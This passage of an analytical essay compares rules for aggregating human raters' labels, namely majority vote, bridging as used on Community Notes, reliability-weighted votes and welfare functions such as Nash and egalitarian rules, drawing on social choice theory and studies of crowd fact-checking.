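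Liberty Matters' *John C. Calhoun and the Merits of Minority Rights* (2021) identifies Calhoun's main purpose as defending the interests of slaveholders. The essay raises the question of why he considered white slaveholders, but not enslaved Black people, a minority that deserved protection. A veto would have let slaveholders block national action against slavery and given the people they enslaved nothing. Bridging has no such purpose, so the origin of the idea does not discredit it. But any veto rule protects only the groups it recognises, and people who supply no ratings cannot block anything, however much an item affects them.

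Calhoun predicted compromise partly because every side feared what would happen without agreement. On Community Notes, no note appears without agreement, which often suits one side, so that side loses nothing by holding out. Raters do not negotiate, so any compromise has to come from the writers, who can propose a milder note.

### A faction that always loses

Calhoun's complaint about majorities does not depend on his remedy. Suppose that 60 raters in faction A and 40 in faction B label 100 items, and they split by faction on every item. Majority vote sides with A on all 100. Each vote satisfies May's conditions, which apply to one vote at a time, regardless of past defeats. Raters get their way on 60% of the items on average, the most that any rule could achieve here, but members of A get their way on every item and members of B on none.

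Bachmann and colleagues discuss this problem as one of *temporal fairness*, or balancing interests over a sequence of decisions. Under one common standard, proportionality, a group with 40% of the people should be able to influence at least 40% of the decisions. If B decided 40 of the 100 items, average satisfaction would fall from 60% to 52%, and members of B would get their way on 40 items instead of none. A developer could approximate this without defining factions by using the label of one randomly chosen rater for each item.

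Bridging does not produce this kind of balance. When everyone in one faction approves and everyone in the other disapproves, the midpoint is 0.50 whatever the size of the factions. With any threshold above 0.50, all 100 items get the default outcome. If the default always suits B, B wins every time, whether it has 5 members or 40. If the default suits each side on about half of the items, the result is more even, but the rule does not ensure this.

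Defenders of majority rule have two standard replies to the objection. The first is that coalitions shift. A party that loses a vote can later offer some members of the winning coalition better terms, and that threat gives the winners a reason to include others. The second is logrolling, or vote trading, in which a minority gives up issues that matter little to it in return for support on the few it considers vital.

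Both replies describe a legislature, where the same people vote on many issues and can negotiate between votes. Raters who label items one at a time typically work separately, without knowing which items are coming or who else will see them, so they have no one to bargain with. They can't propose an alternative that would attract part of the other side, because they can only judge the item in front of them. They also can't easily reverse a defeat, since a label may enter the training data without another vote. McGann's argument is therefore weaker here, because it relies on the losers being able to overturn an outcome.

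Majorities can still shift without any bargaining if different items divide raters in different ways. A rater who is outvoted on the length of an answer may be in the majority on its tone. This is plausible for ordinary requests, since Zhang and colleagues found that many splits in everyday training data come from preferences about detail. It is less plausible for abortion or gun control, where the same people may disagree on item after item. A developer can check by counting how often the majority overrules each rater across the dataset. If the losses are concentrated in one group, shifting majorities can't be used to defend majority vote for that dataset.

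### Strong and weak preferences

Majority vote also counts a mild preference as much as an intense one. If 60 raters each gain 1 unit of welfare from an answer and 40 each lose 3, the answer passes despite a net loss of 60 units. One reply is that nobody can measure such units reliably, and that people would exaggerate if stronger feelings earned them more influence.

Another reply is that when voting is voluntary and takes some effort, people who care more are more likely to vote. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* shows that, in large elections of this kind, majority rule therefore selects the option with the greater total benefit. Among supermajority rules, only simple majority has this property. When one option needs twice as many votes as the other, the outcome is the same as if total benefit were calculated with four times as much weight on supporters of the option that needs fewer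 votes.

This reply does not work for paid raters who must label every item in a batch, because their turnout doesn't show how strongly they feel. It is stronger for Community Notes, where volunteer raters can skip a note. But a result about large elections may not apply to notes with only a few ratings, and the people with the most at stake may not be raters.

### More than two options

With three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers P, Q, R from best to worst, another third rank them Q, R, P, and the rest rank them R, P, Q. Two-thirds prefer P to Q, two-thirds prefer Q to R, and two-thirds prefer R to P. Whichever answer the developer chooses, two-thirds of raters would have preferred the same alternative.

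May's theorem covers only choices between two options. May suggested that a group could choose among more options by combining its choices between pairs. According to Hansen, the economist Kenneth Arrow objected that this works only if the pairwise results are consistent, so that a group that prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R. Arrow added that many methods satisfy May's conditions when there are more than two options, including choosing the option with the most first places and adding up rank scores. Majority vote is then no longer the only rule that meets them.

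Some political theorists welcome cycles because they keep any win or loss from being permanent, but this is of little benefit to raters who vote only once. A developer who needs a single winner can use a rule that resolves cycles, such as the Schulze method, but must then justify the extra steps on grounds other than May's theorem.

Training a reward model hides the problem without resolving it. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one number, so it cannot represent a cycle. If every pair of these three answers appears equally often in the data, the best fit gives all three the same reward, and the model predicts an even split on each pair, although the raters divided two to one every time.

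## The case from accuracy

When majority preferences form a cycle, one answer may still be the best, in which case the cycle only means that many raters made mistakes. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, distinguish voting to reach a compromise among people's preferences from voting to make an objectively correct decision.

Someone who wants a correct decision treats each vote as evidence. A rater who marks a claim as false gives the developer some information, even if that rater is often wrong. The best rule is the one that gives the right answer most often, and it need not treat all raters equally. This approach suits questions such as whether a quotation is genuine or whether a vaccine causes a particular illness.

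### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the argument its classic form in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every rater picks the correct answer with the same probability *p*, that *p* is above one half, and that raters err independently, so one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. It also assumes that raters report what they believe, although a rater who wants to sway the outcome may not. A majority of an odd number *n* of raters is then right with probability

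Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

Here *k* is the number of raters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters from *n*. With three or more raters, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of raters grows.

If each rater is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three raters, about 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101, because individual errors average out. Among 101 raters, about 61 will be right on a typical item, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average.

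The gain is much smaller when raters barely beat chance. If each rater is right 51% of the time, a majority of 101 raters is right only 58% of the time. When raters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time with 11 raters and 2% of the time with 101, so a large majority for an answer is strong evidence that the answer is wrong.

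When there are more than two options, the Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. Suppose 40 raters rank three answers P, Q, R, another 35 rank them Q, R, P, and 25 rank them R, P, Q. Majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, so no ranking agrees with every majority. The Kemeny rule chooses P, Q, R, which contradicts 120 judgments, fewer than any other ranking. Azari Soufiani and colleagues explain that the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true ranking under a standard model in which each rater reports a noisy copy of the truth. They also show that a rule that picks the option most likely to be *best* can reject an option that more than half of the raters put first. That result is acceptable if the aim is accuracy, though supporters of majority rule would object to it.

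### Weighting raters by reliability

A developer who knows how often each rater is right can do better than a simple count. Start by treating the two possible answers as equally likely. A vote from a rater with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds on that rater's answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). The factors for independent raters multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The most accurate rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each rater has the weight

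ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

This log-odds weight is 0.41 for a rater who is right 60% of the time and 2.20 for one who is right 90% of the time. A rater at 50% has a weight of zero. A rater at 40% has a weight of −0.41, because a vote from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the other answer.

Suppose one rater on a panel is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. If votes are weighted by the log odds of being right, the better rater has a weight of 2.20 and the other four have a combined weight of 1.62. The better rater therefore always decides, and the panel is right 90% of the time. A simple majority of the same five people is right only 79% of the time.

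Developers rarely know these accuracies in advance. Dawid and Skene's method estimates them from the votes, as Li and Yu (2014) explain in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*. Each rater has a *confusion matrix*, a table showing how often that person gives each label to items of each true class, which captures habits as well as skill. For example, a lenient rater might accept 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones. Her acceptance raises the odds that a claim is true by a factor of only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, while her rejection raises the odds that it is false by a factor of 0.5/0.1 = 5.

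The program can start with the majority labels as a first guess at the truth and use them to estimate each rater's confusion matrix. It then recalculates how likely each label is, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Li and Yu warn that the program may settle on a solution that isn't the best, and that full confusion matrices often fit noise when the dataset is small. A simpler version estimates a single accuracy for each rater. Li and Yu's own method, which repeatedly updates the weights in a weighted majority vote, did at least as well as the leading methods in their experiments and ran about a hundred times faster.

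All these methods assume that raters err independently once the true label is fixed, but members of a faction err together. Consider 60 raters in faction A and 40 in faction B who vote as blocs and differ on half of the items. Majority vote gives every item A's label, so A's members appear to be right 100% of the time and B's members 50%. B's votes therefore get a weight of zero, and further rounds change nothing. The result would be the same if B were right about every item. Treating A as the standard fits the data better only because it counts 40 people's votes as errors on each disputed item instead of 60.

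*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes a proposal by Alimohammadi and colleagues to weight raters by demonstrated reliability instead of agreement with others. This would avoid the problem, but the platform would need some items with known answers to test raters on.

### What two factions can establish

In the extreme case, all members of the larger faction judge every item alike and are right 60% of the time. Majority vote is then right 60% of the time, whether the faction has 11 members or a million, because the additional votes add no new evidence.

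Now suppose the smaller faction also votes as a bloc with 60% accuracy, and the two factions err independently. Both are right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of items, and both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. They therefore agree on 52% of items and are right on 36/52, or about 69%, of those. On the other 48%, each faction is right half the time, so the votes give no reason to prefer either answer.

Out of 100 items, majority vote labels 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. A rule that requires both factions to agree labels 36 correctly and 16 incorrectly, and leaves 48 unlabeled. Following the larger faction on those 48 would add 24 right labels and 24 wrong ones. Leaving them blank therefore makes no net difference if a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, and is better if wrong labels do more harm. If a wrong label does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a right one does good, even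 the labels that both factions support do more harm than good overall.

The value of agreement depends on how the two factions' errors are related. In every row of this table, each faction is right 60% of the time.

| Relation between the factions' errors | Items on which they agree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| They are never wrong about the same item | 20% | 100% |
| They err independently | 52% | 69% |
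| They judge alike on half of the items and err independently on the rest | 76% | 63% |
| They are always wrong about the same items | 100% | 60% |

Bridging works best when each faction believes falsehoods that flatter its own side and rejects truths that embarrass it. The factions then make mistakes about different claims, so a claim that both accept is very likely to be true. Bridging doesn't help if both sides believe the same myth or rely on the same mistaken news report. In the table, accuracy falls as the rate of agreement rises, so a high rate is not reassuring in itself.

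Members of a real faction share only some of their errors. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.1, the average of *n* votes is as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + 0.1(*n* − 1)) independent votes. A faction of 70 is then equivalent to 8.9 independent raters, a faction of 30 to 7.7, and no faction to more than 10. If members of both factions are equally reliable and the two factions err independently of each other, the most accurate weights for their average ratings are about 54 to 46, whereas a simple average of all 100 raters uses 70 to 30.

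These weights help defend bridging against the complaint that it counts some people's votes more than others'. *Community by Design* (2025) describes how Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source projects, allows for correlated errors within groups. As a compromise, Gitcoin makes a group's weight grow more slowly than its membership, following the square-root principle that Penrose proposed in 1946. Under an exact square-root rule, factions of 70 and 30 would have weights of about 60 to 40.

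### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether ordinary people can judge news as well as professionals. They used 207 articles from a set that Facebook's systems had selected because they concerned civic or health topics, seemed likely to be false, or were spreading widely. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans online, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Everyone answered seven questions related to accuracy, which the researchers averaged into one score.

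The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was 0.62. The correlation between a politically balanced crowd of eight people who could see the publisher's name and the fact-checkers' average was 0.58, not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 people, it was 0.66, which was significantly higher. Given one true article and one that was not, a crowd of 26 scored the true one higher 86% of the time.

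The comparison favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers contains less individual error than one fact-checker's score and is easier to match. If every pair of fact-checkers correlated at 0.62, a fourth of similar quality would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. The crowd therefore came close to a professional but did not surpass one. This is still impressive, since raters spent about 36 seconds on each article and ten of them cost roughly $0.90 per article.

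The crowd was less accurate on articles that the fact-checkers disagreed about. A large enough crowd ranked a true article above an untrue one 90–92% of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous, compared with 74–78% when they were split. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) similarly found that crowds separated true statements from false ones reasonably well but were less accurate on statements in between.

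Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd made up only of Democrats did not do significantly better than a balanced crowd of the same size. Allen and colleagues explain that less accurate raters do little harm in a large enough crowd if their errors are uncorrelated, because those errors cancel out. This supports giving the two factions equal weight, but not a veto, because the researchers averaged the ratings, so one side's confidence could make up for the other's doubt.

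The fact-checkers' scores were also judgments, and many Republicans would dispute them. If the fact-checkers lean towards one party, the study partly measures agreement with that party. Wojcik and colleagues cite conflicting results from other research. In one study, well-informed crowdworkers did worse than professionals even with help from algorithms, while in another, a large enough panel did better than three expert journalists.

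These results may not carry over to Community Notes. Allen and colleagues gave the same warning about Birdwatch, because they assigned articles at random, while volunteers on the platform choose what to rate. Wojcik and colleagues cite evidence that Birdwatch contributors tended to rate content from the opposing political side. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) makes the more general point that a crowd able to judge accurately will not necessarily do so.

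### The accuracy of Community Notes

In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, John Ayers and colleagues checked the accuracy of Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines on X. They found 657 such notes among 45,783 from the year after December 2022, according to the Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that the reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, checked a random sample of 205. They judged 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. The reviewers had agreed on accuracy in 96% of cases before they resolved their differences.

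The sample probably contained only notes that X had displayed, since The Washington Times (2024) describes the 657 notes as "appended" to posts. If so, the study cannot show whether the notes that X held back were less accurate. The notes also mostly addressed obvious misinformation, which is easier to correct than claims that experts disagree about.

Even a very high accuracy rate is weak evidence about the rule that chose the notes, because the rate depends heavily on what people write. Suppose that 90% of proposed notes are accurate, and that two factions, voting as blocs, each judge 60% of notes correctly and err independently. Out of 1,000 notes, the larger faction alone would pass 580, of which 93% are accurate. Both factions would pass 340, of which 95% are accurate. Requiring agreement therefore removes 24 inaccurate notes, but also 216 accurate ones. This is worthwhile only if an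 inaccurate note does more than nine times as much harm as an accurate one does good.

In this example, 64% of the accurate notes stay hidden, and the real share may be as high. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation did not gain enough agreement to appear. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) also cites evidence that most misleading posts with an accurate note never display it. Some of these notes may be missing because they had too few ratings, rather than because of bridging.

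Some of the notes' accuracy may come from professional fact-checkers. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, examined 664,000 English notes on misleading posts, excluding those about advertising, spam and phishing. At least 5% of these notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they found unhelpful. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful community moderation relies heavily on professional fact-checking.

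Stewart and colleagues call the notes' reliance on fact-checkers minimal. Of 671,358 notes in all languages from September 2024 to June 2025, 3.2% cited a fact-checker certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. X displayed 12.7% of the notes that cited one and 8.1% of the others. The two studies differ partly in what they counted, since Borenstein and colleagues also included fact-checks by organisations without that certification. Neither study can identify notes whose writers learned something from a fact-check but cited the original source.

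The link to fact-checks also matters for the jury theorem, because a reliable source that both factions consult makes each of them more accurate but also more likely to repeat the same error. Political opponents can share other sources too. Andreou and Sirivianos find a second divide among Community Notes raters that is largely independent of left and right, and interpret it as trust in institutions. If they are right, a Democrat and a Republican who both trust a public health agency may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than we would expect from their party labels.

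### Bridging against simple averaging

None of these studies applies both bridging and a simple average to the same notes and checks the results against an answer key. The Birdwatch experiment compared rules by their effect on readers' beliefs and by how helpful readers found the notes. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, study the switch to bridging in March 2022, but they measure polarisation, not accuracy.

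Simulations can supply the missing correct answers, because the researcher decides in advance which notes are good. Andreou and Sirivianos describe a simulation by Truong and colleagues (2025) in which the Community Notes algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes and small coordinated groups could change which notes appeared. But the result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how raters err. The accuracy case for bridging also depends on how raters err. It is plausible that opposing factions make different mistakes, but the evidence is indirect.

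### Moral labels

A fact-checker can find out where someone took a photograph, but there is no similar way to check whether an AI system should help a user write a cruel joke. A developer therefore can't measure whether raters are right about questions like this 60% of the time or 40%, and needs a view about ethics to say what their votes are evidence of.

A moral realist holds that moral questions have right answers whatever anyone thinks. Votes are evidence of those answers, and the jury theorem applies in principle, but without an answer key the realist can't check its assumptions. One assumption is that raters make independent errors, which is unlikely because they learn their moral views from families, religions and media that they share with many others. Disagreement does limit how accurate raters can be. If two factions give opposite answers on 40% of items, one of them is wrong each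 time, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 80%. It could be much lower. Large majorities have accepted practices that most people now consider terrible, so a realist has to allow that today's raters could be worse than chance on some questions.

For a relativist, moral judgments are true or false only by the standards of some community. A rater can still be mistaken, because she may misjudge what her own community's standards imply. Votes from factions A and B are therefore evidence about two different questions. A developer could sensibly use Dawid and Skene's method within each faction, but pooling the votes would count B's correct answers to its own question as errors about A's. Approval from both factions is evidence only that an item meets both sets of standards, since on this view there is no single truth that both are trying to find.

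A proceduralist thinks a fair procedure makes its own result right. Someone voting for a mayor, for example, is helping to decide who holds the office rather than guessing who already holds it. On this view, labels can be wrong only if the procedure was flawed, such as by a miscount, so there is no separate accuracy to maximise. The choice between rules then depends on fairness, as it did for May. Some proceduralists instead define the right label as whatever people would accept after informed discussion. Actual votes are then evidence of what people would accept. A developer can partly test that evidence by asking a sample of raters to deliberate and comparing their answers before and after.

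Allen and colleagues' study gives no reason to think that skill at judging factual items carries over to moral ones. Suppose raters' votes on moral items were weighted by their reliability on factual items. If one faction's members were right on 65% of factual items and the other's on 60%, each vote from the more accurate faction would count for about 50% more. Democrats in the study agreed more with the fact-checkers, so this method would give them extra influence over moral labels because of how they judged news articles.

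Many contested labels combine a question of fact with a question of value. Raters who disagree about an answer on drug doses may disagree about how dangerous a dose is, or about how much danger an adult should be free to accept. A developer can ask raters these questions separately and apply an accuracy rule only to their judgments of how dangerous the dose is.

### Testing the factual claim

Researchers could compare the rules directly by drawing a random sample of proposed notes, including those that X never displayed, and asking experts to judge their accuracy without seeing the ratings. Because fact-checkers often disagree, each note would need several experts, including some whom each faction trusts. The best evidence of accuracy would come from claims that can be checked against later records, such as an election count or a court ruling.

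The researchers would then apply majority vote, a balanced average, bridging and reliability weights to the same ratings. They would have to set the thresholds so that every rule displayed the same number of notes, because a strict rule could otherwise score higher on accuracy just by displaying fewer. The study would need roughly 2,200 displayed notes from each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 93% and 95% accuracy. Checking only the notes on which the rules differ would take much less work.

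The same data would show how often both factions misjudge the same note. If each faction misjudges 40% of notes and their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same note 16% of the time. A figure well below 16% would be strong evidence for bridging, while a figure close to 40% would mean that agreement across factions adds almost nothing.

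## The case for welfare rules

Majority vote counts mild and strong preferences equally, and an accuracy rule has nothing to estimate if a question has no right answer. Supporters of welfare rules think a label should serve the people it affects. They want developers to find out how good or bad each option is for each of those people and choose the option that leaves the group best off.

Welfare rules treat a rating as a measure of benefit to the person who gives it. This is reasonable when users score help they received themselves. But paid raters often score answers written for someone else, and a low score may express concern for that person, or a view about what is right, even if the rater loses nothing. In that case, a welfare rule adds up opinions as if they were benefits.

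Even perfect measurements would not determine which option is best for the group when one member's gain is another's loss. The utilitarian rule ranks options by their average rating, and the egalitarian rule ranks them only by their lowest. Nash welfare, which multiplies the ratings, falls between the two.

### A family of welfare functions

All three rules are cases of one formula, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used to choose statements for small groups. Their participants wrote down opinions on British policy questions, and a language model drafted statements that the group might accept. A reward model predicted how strongly each participant would agree with each draft. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the predicted scores of *n* people, the welfare of the group is

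*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0, *W* is the average score. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so the *n*th root of the product of the scores is used instead, which ranks options the same way as the product. As α goes to infinity, *W* approaches the lowest score. Blair and colleagues' formula from the introduction is the same with *p* = 1 − α, except that it combines the scores of factions, weighted by size, rather than the scores of individuals.

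The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. A small improvement for a rater with score *u* counts in proportion to 1/*u*^α. The same small improvement therefore counts equally for a rater at 2 and a rater at 6 when α is 0, but it counts three times as much for the rater at 2 when α is 1, and nine times as much when α is 2.

Bakker and colleagues note that every welfare function satisfying six axioms belongs to this family. Among other things, the axioms require that individuals be treated equally and that multiplying everyone's scores by the same number leave the ranking of options unchanged. The axioms do not determine α, so a developer still has to decide how much inequality matters.

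### Five raters and three statements

Five people rate three statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Ratings | Average | Product | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | **5.8** | 2,401 | 1 |
| T | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.8 | 2,500 | **4** |
| U | 6, 6, 6, 6, 2 | 5.2 | **2,592** | 2 |

The utilitarian rule picks S, which four people love and the fifth gives the lowest score on the scale. The egalitarian rule picks T, which nobody loves or strongly dislikes, and the Nash welfare rule picks U.

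Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, as *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) points out, so the product responds to proportional changes. Moving from S to U lowers four raters' scores by a seventh each but doubles the fifth's, which is just enough to put U ahead.

U has the highest welfare only when α is between about 0.92 and 1.08. S wins below that range and T wins above it. Someone who chose α = 1 as a compromise might not expect a shift of less than 0.1 to change the winner.

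### Where the scale starts

The result also depends on the number the scale starts from. If the developer records the same ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, every score falls by 1. The averages also fall by 1 and keep their order, and T still has the highest minimum. But the products become 768 for T, 625 for U and 0 for S, so Nash welfare now picks T, even though no rater has changed their mind about any statement.

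Subtracting 1 takes away half of a score of 2 but only a sixth of a score of 6, so it makes the unhappy rater proportionally worse off. The shift matters at every value of α except 0 and infinity. At α = 0.8, the formula picks S on the scale from 1 to 7 and T on the scale from 0 to 6. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's report of "α = 0.8" unless they also know where the scale put zero.

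One advantage of Nash welfare over the average and the minimum is that its choice doesn't depend on the units of each rater's scale. If the fifth rater's numbers were three times as large, all three products would triple and U would still win. The sums would become 31 for S, 32 for T and 30 for U, so the winner by average would change from S to T. The winner by minimum would change from T to U, because U's lowest score would no longer come from the fifth rater.

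In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a family of welfare rules that averages exponentials of the scores instead of powers, so the choice does not depend on where the scale puts zero. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) builds on this family. Adding 1 to every score adds 1 to every option's welfare, so the two scales give the same choice. However, the choice can now depend on the units even when all raters share them, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the parameter. For the five raters, this family picks S when aversion to inequality is weak and T when it is strong, and it never picks U.

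### Yes-or-no votes

If votes are recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, a single no makes both the product and the minimum zero. An answer that 99 of 100 raters approve of then ties with an answer that only one approves of. Only unanimous approval scores higher, so these two rules need graded ratings to be of much use.

With yes-or-no votes, fixes to the product and egalitarian rules tend to turn them into majority vote. If the developer records yes as 2 and no as 1, each approval doubles the product, so the answer with the most approvals wins. A common extension of the egalitarian rule breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on, which also selects the answer with the fewest noes. Values of α between 0 and 1 rank answers by the number of approvals without any fix.

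Nash welfare can use simple votes in another way if the outcome is a mixture of answers. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) multiplies together each person's probability of getting an option they favour. If 60 raters favour answer A, 40 favour B, and a model gives A with probability *q*, the product is *q*⁶⁰(1 − *q*)⁴⁰, which is highest at *q* = 0.6. Maximizing the average probability instead would mean always giving A, while maximizing the lowest would mean giving each answer half the time. The Nash result is the same as following one randomly chosen rater each time. It is more suitable for a model that answers many similar requests than for a single decision that everyone must live with.

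### Harsanyi's defence of the average

The economist John Harsanyi argued for the utilitarian rule by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five raters has an expected rating of 5.8 for S and 4.8 for T. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) held that a person in this position should maximise expected utility, and that doing so leads to a utilitarian morality.

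Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to reward models. The theorem assumes that each person and the group as a whole rank gambles by expected utility. It also assumes that the group's ranking treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, the group must rank options by the sum of individual utilities.

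A case with two people shows why. In outcome A, Ann gets a utility of 6 and Ben gets 2, and in outcome B they swap. By symmetry, A and B are equally good for the group, so a coin toss between them is as good as either. The toss gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 4 each, so both are indifferent between it and an outcome C in which each gets 4 for certain. C must therefore be as good for the group as the toss, and so as good as A. This means a split of 6 and 2 is no worse than a split of 4 and 4, and only the total matters.

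An egalitarian can reject the claim that the toss is only as good as A, because the toss gives Ben a chance he doesn't have under A. The theorem also doesn't show whether Ann's 6 and Ben's 6 are the same amount of benefit. But its focus on gambles has some relevance to AI, since a language model typically draws its answer at random from many possible ones, and training changes the odds.

### Nash and the disagreement point

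The mathematician John Nash studied bargaining, in which parties must agree on one of several outcomes. If they fail, each gets a fallback, and the list of fallbacks is called the *disagreement point* (*Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, 2026). Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. He proved that no other solution satisfies all of his axioms (*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, 2025). One axiom is that the choice should not depend on the units or zero of anyone's utility scale. Another is that removing an unchosen option should not change the result.

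The disagreement point gives the scale a meaningful zero. For AI answers, it could be each rater's score for the default outcome, such as a refusal. Suppose the first four raters would give a refusal 3 and the fifth would give it 1. The product of gains is then 0 for S, 48 for T and 81 for U, so U wins. If the fifth rater would give a refusal 2 instead, that rater gains nothing from U, so U's product falls to 0 and T wins. Adding a constant to all of one rater's scores, including the score for the refusal, does not change the products.

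Measuring each rater's gains from their fallback makes the strongest case for Nash welfare, because the developer no longer has to compare one person's scale with another's. But it also gives every rater a veto over any option that leaves them below their fallback, so a rater who is happy with a refusal can block almost anything. The developer also has to ask about the fallback, which few do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the fallback as something a designer must specify "and usually leaves implicit".

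*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI safety risks as two-player games, takes each player's lowest payoff in the game as zero. This avoids an extra question but makes the zero depend on which options are in the set. Among S, T and U, the lowest score is 5 for the first four raters and 1 for the fifth, and U has the largest product of gains. If we add a statement that everyone rates 1, the gains become the same as on the scale from 0 to 6, and T wins, although nobody wanted the new statement. This violates Nash's condition about unchosen options, which the measured version of the rule satisfies.

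### Rawls and the worst-off

People often call the egalitarian rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. He wanted inequalities in a society to work to the greatest benefit of its worst-off members, but he was writing about basic institutions such as constitutions and systems of property. He measured people's positions by goods such as income and wealth, not by how satisfied they were. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that in Rawls's later work the benchmark is an equal division of those goods. The rater least satisfied with an answer about taxes may be a millionaire, so a low rating doesn't mean that the rater is among society's worst-off.

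Harsanyi argued against maximin, the principle of judging an option by its worst result. In his example, someone living in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which might crash. Maximin rules out the Chicago job, however small the risk of a crash.

This example is about one person's choice under uncertainty. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, said that his standard for a fair distribution was very different from a rule for such choices, and he gave independent reasons for it. But the egalitarian rule raises a similar problem for fairness between people, because it prefers an answer that 100 people rate 3 to one that 99 rate 7 and one rates 2.

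The strongest reply is that nobody experiences the sum of 99 people's small gains, while one person bears the whole of a serious loss. This is persuasive if that person gave a low score because the answer humiliates them or exposes them to danger. It is much less so if they found the tone irritating, but a rating scale gives both complaints the same number.

### Comparing one rater's scores with another's

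One person's 6 may represent the same level of welfare as another's 4. Reviewing Rawls's theory, Arrow asked how anyone knows other people's welfare well enough to apply a principle of justice. The three rules require different answers.

| Rule | What the developer must be able to compare | What makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Whether a one-point gain is worth the same to different raters | Where each rater's scale starts |
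| Nash, with measured fallbacks | Nothing between raters, but each rater's options with that rater's fallback | The start and the units of each rater's scale |
| Egalitarian | Whether one rater's 4 is better or worse than another's 3 | How large the gap between two scores is |

A developer could avoid comparing welfare between people by using only rankings, but Arrow proved that no rule based only on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more options. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, think the most promising way around this result is to use more information about people's welfare, including comparisons between people. A welfare function gives each option one number, so it cannot produce cycles, as majority vote can.

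Rankings, like simple votes, don't record how strongly people feel. Economists and computer scientists call the resulting loss of welfare *distortion*, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies it for language models. In a related result, *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) proves that no method that knows only the direction in which each party would like to move can find Nash's solution in every bargaining problem. But people often know which outcome they want and struggle to put a number on how much they want it, so the information welfare rules need is harder to collect than a ranking.

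One way around the problem is to rescale each rater's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so a rater who thinks the answers are nearly identical gets as much influence as one whose safety depends on the choice. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2022) argues that the old claim that social choice requires comparisons between people is false if taken narrowly but defensible, in a revised form, if taken more broadly.

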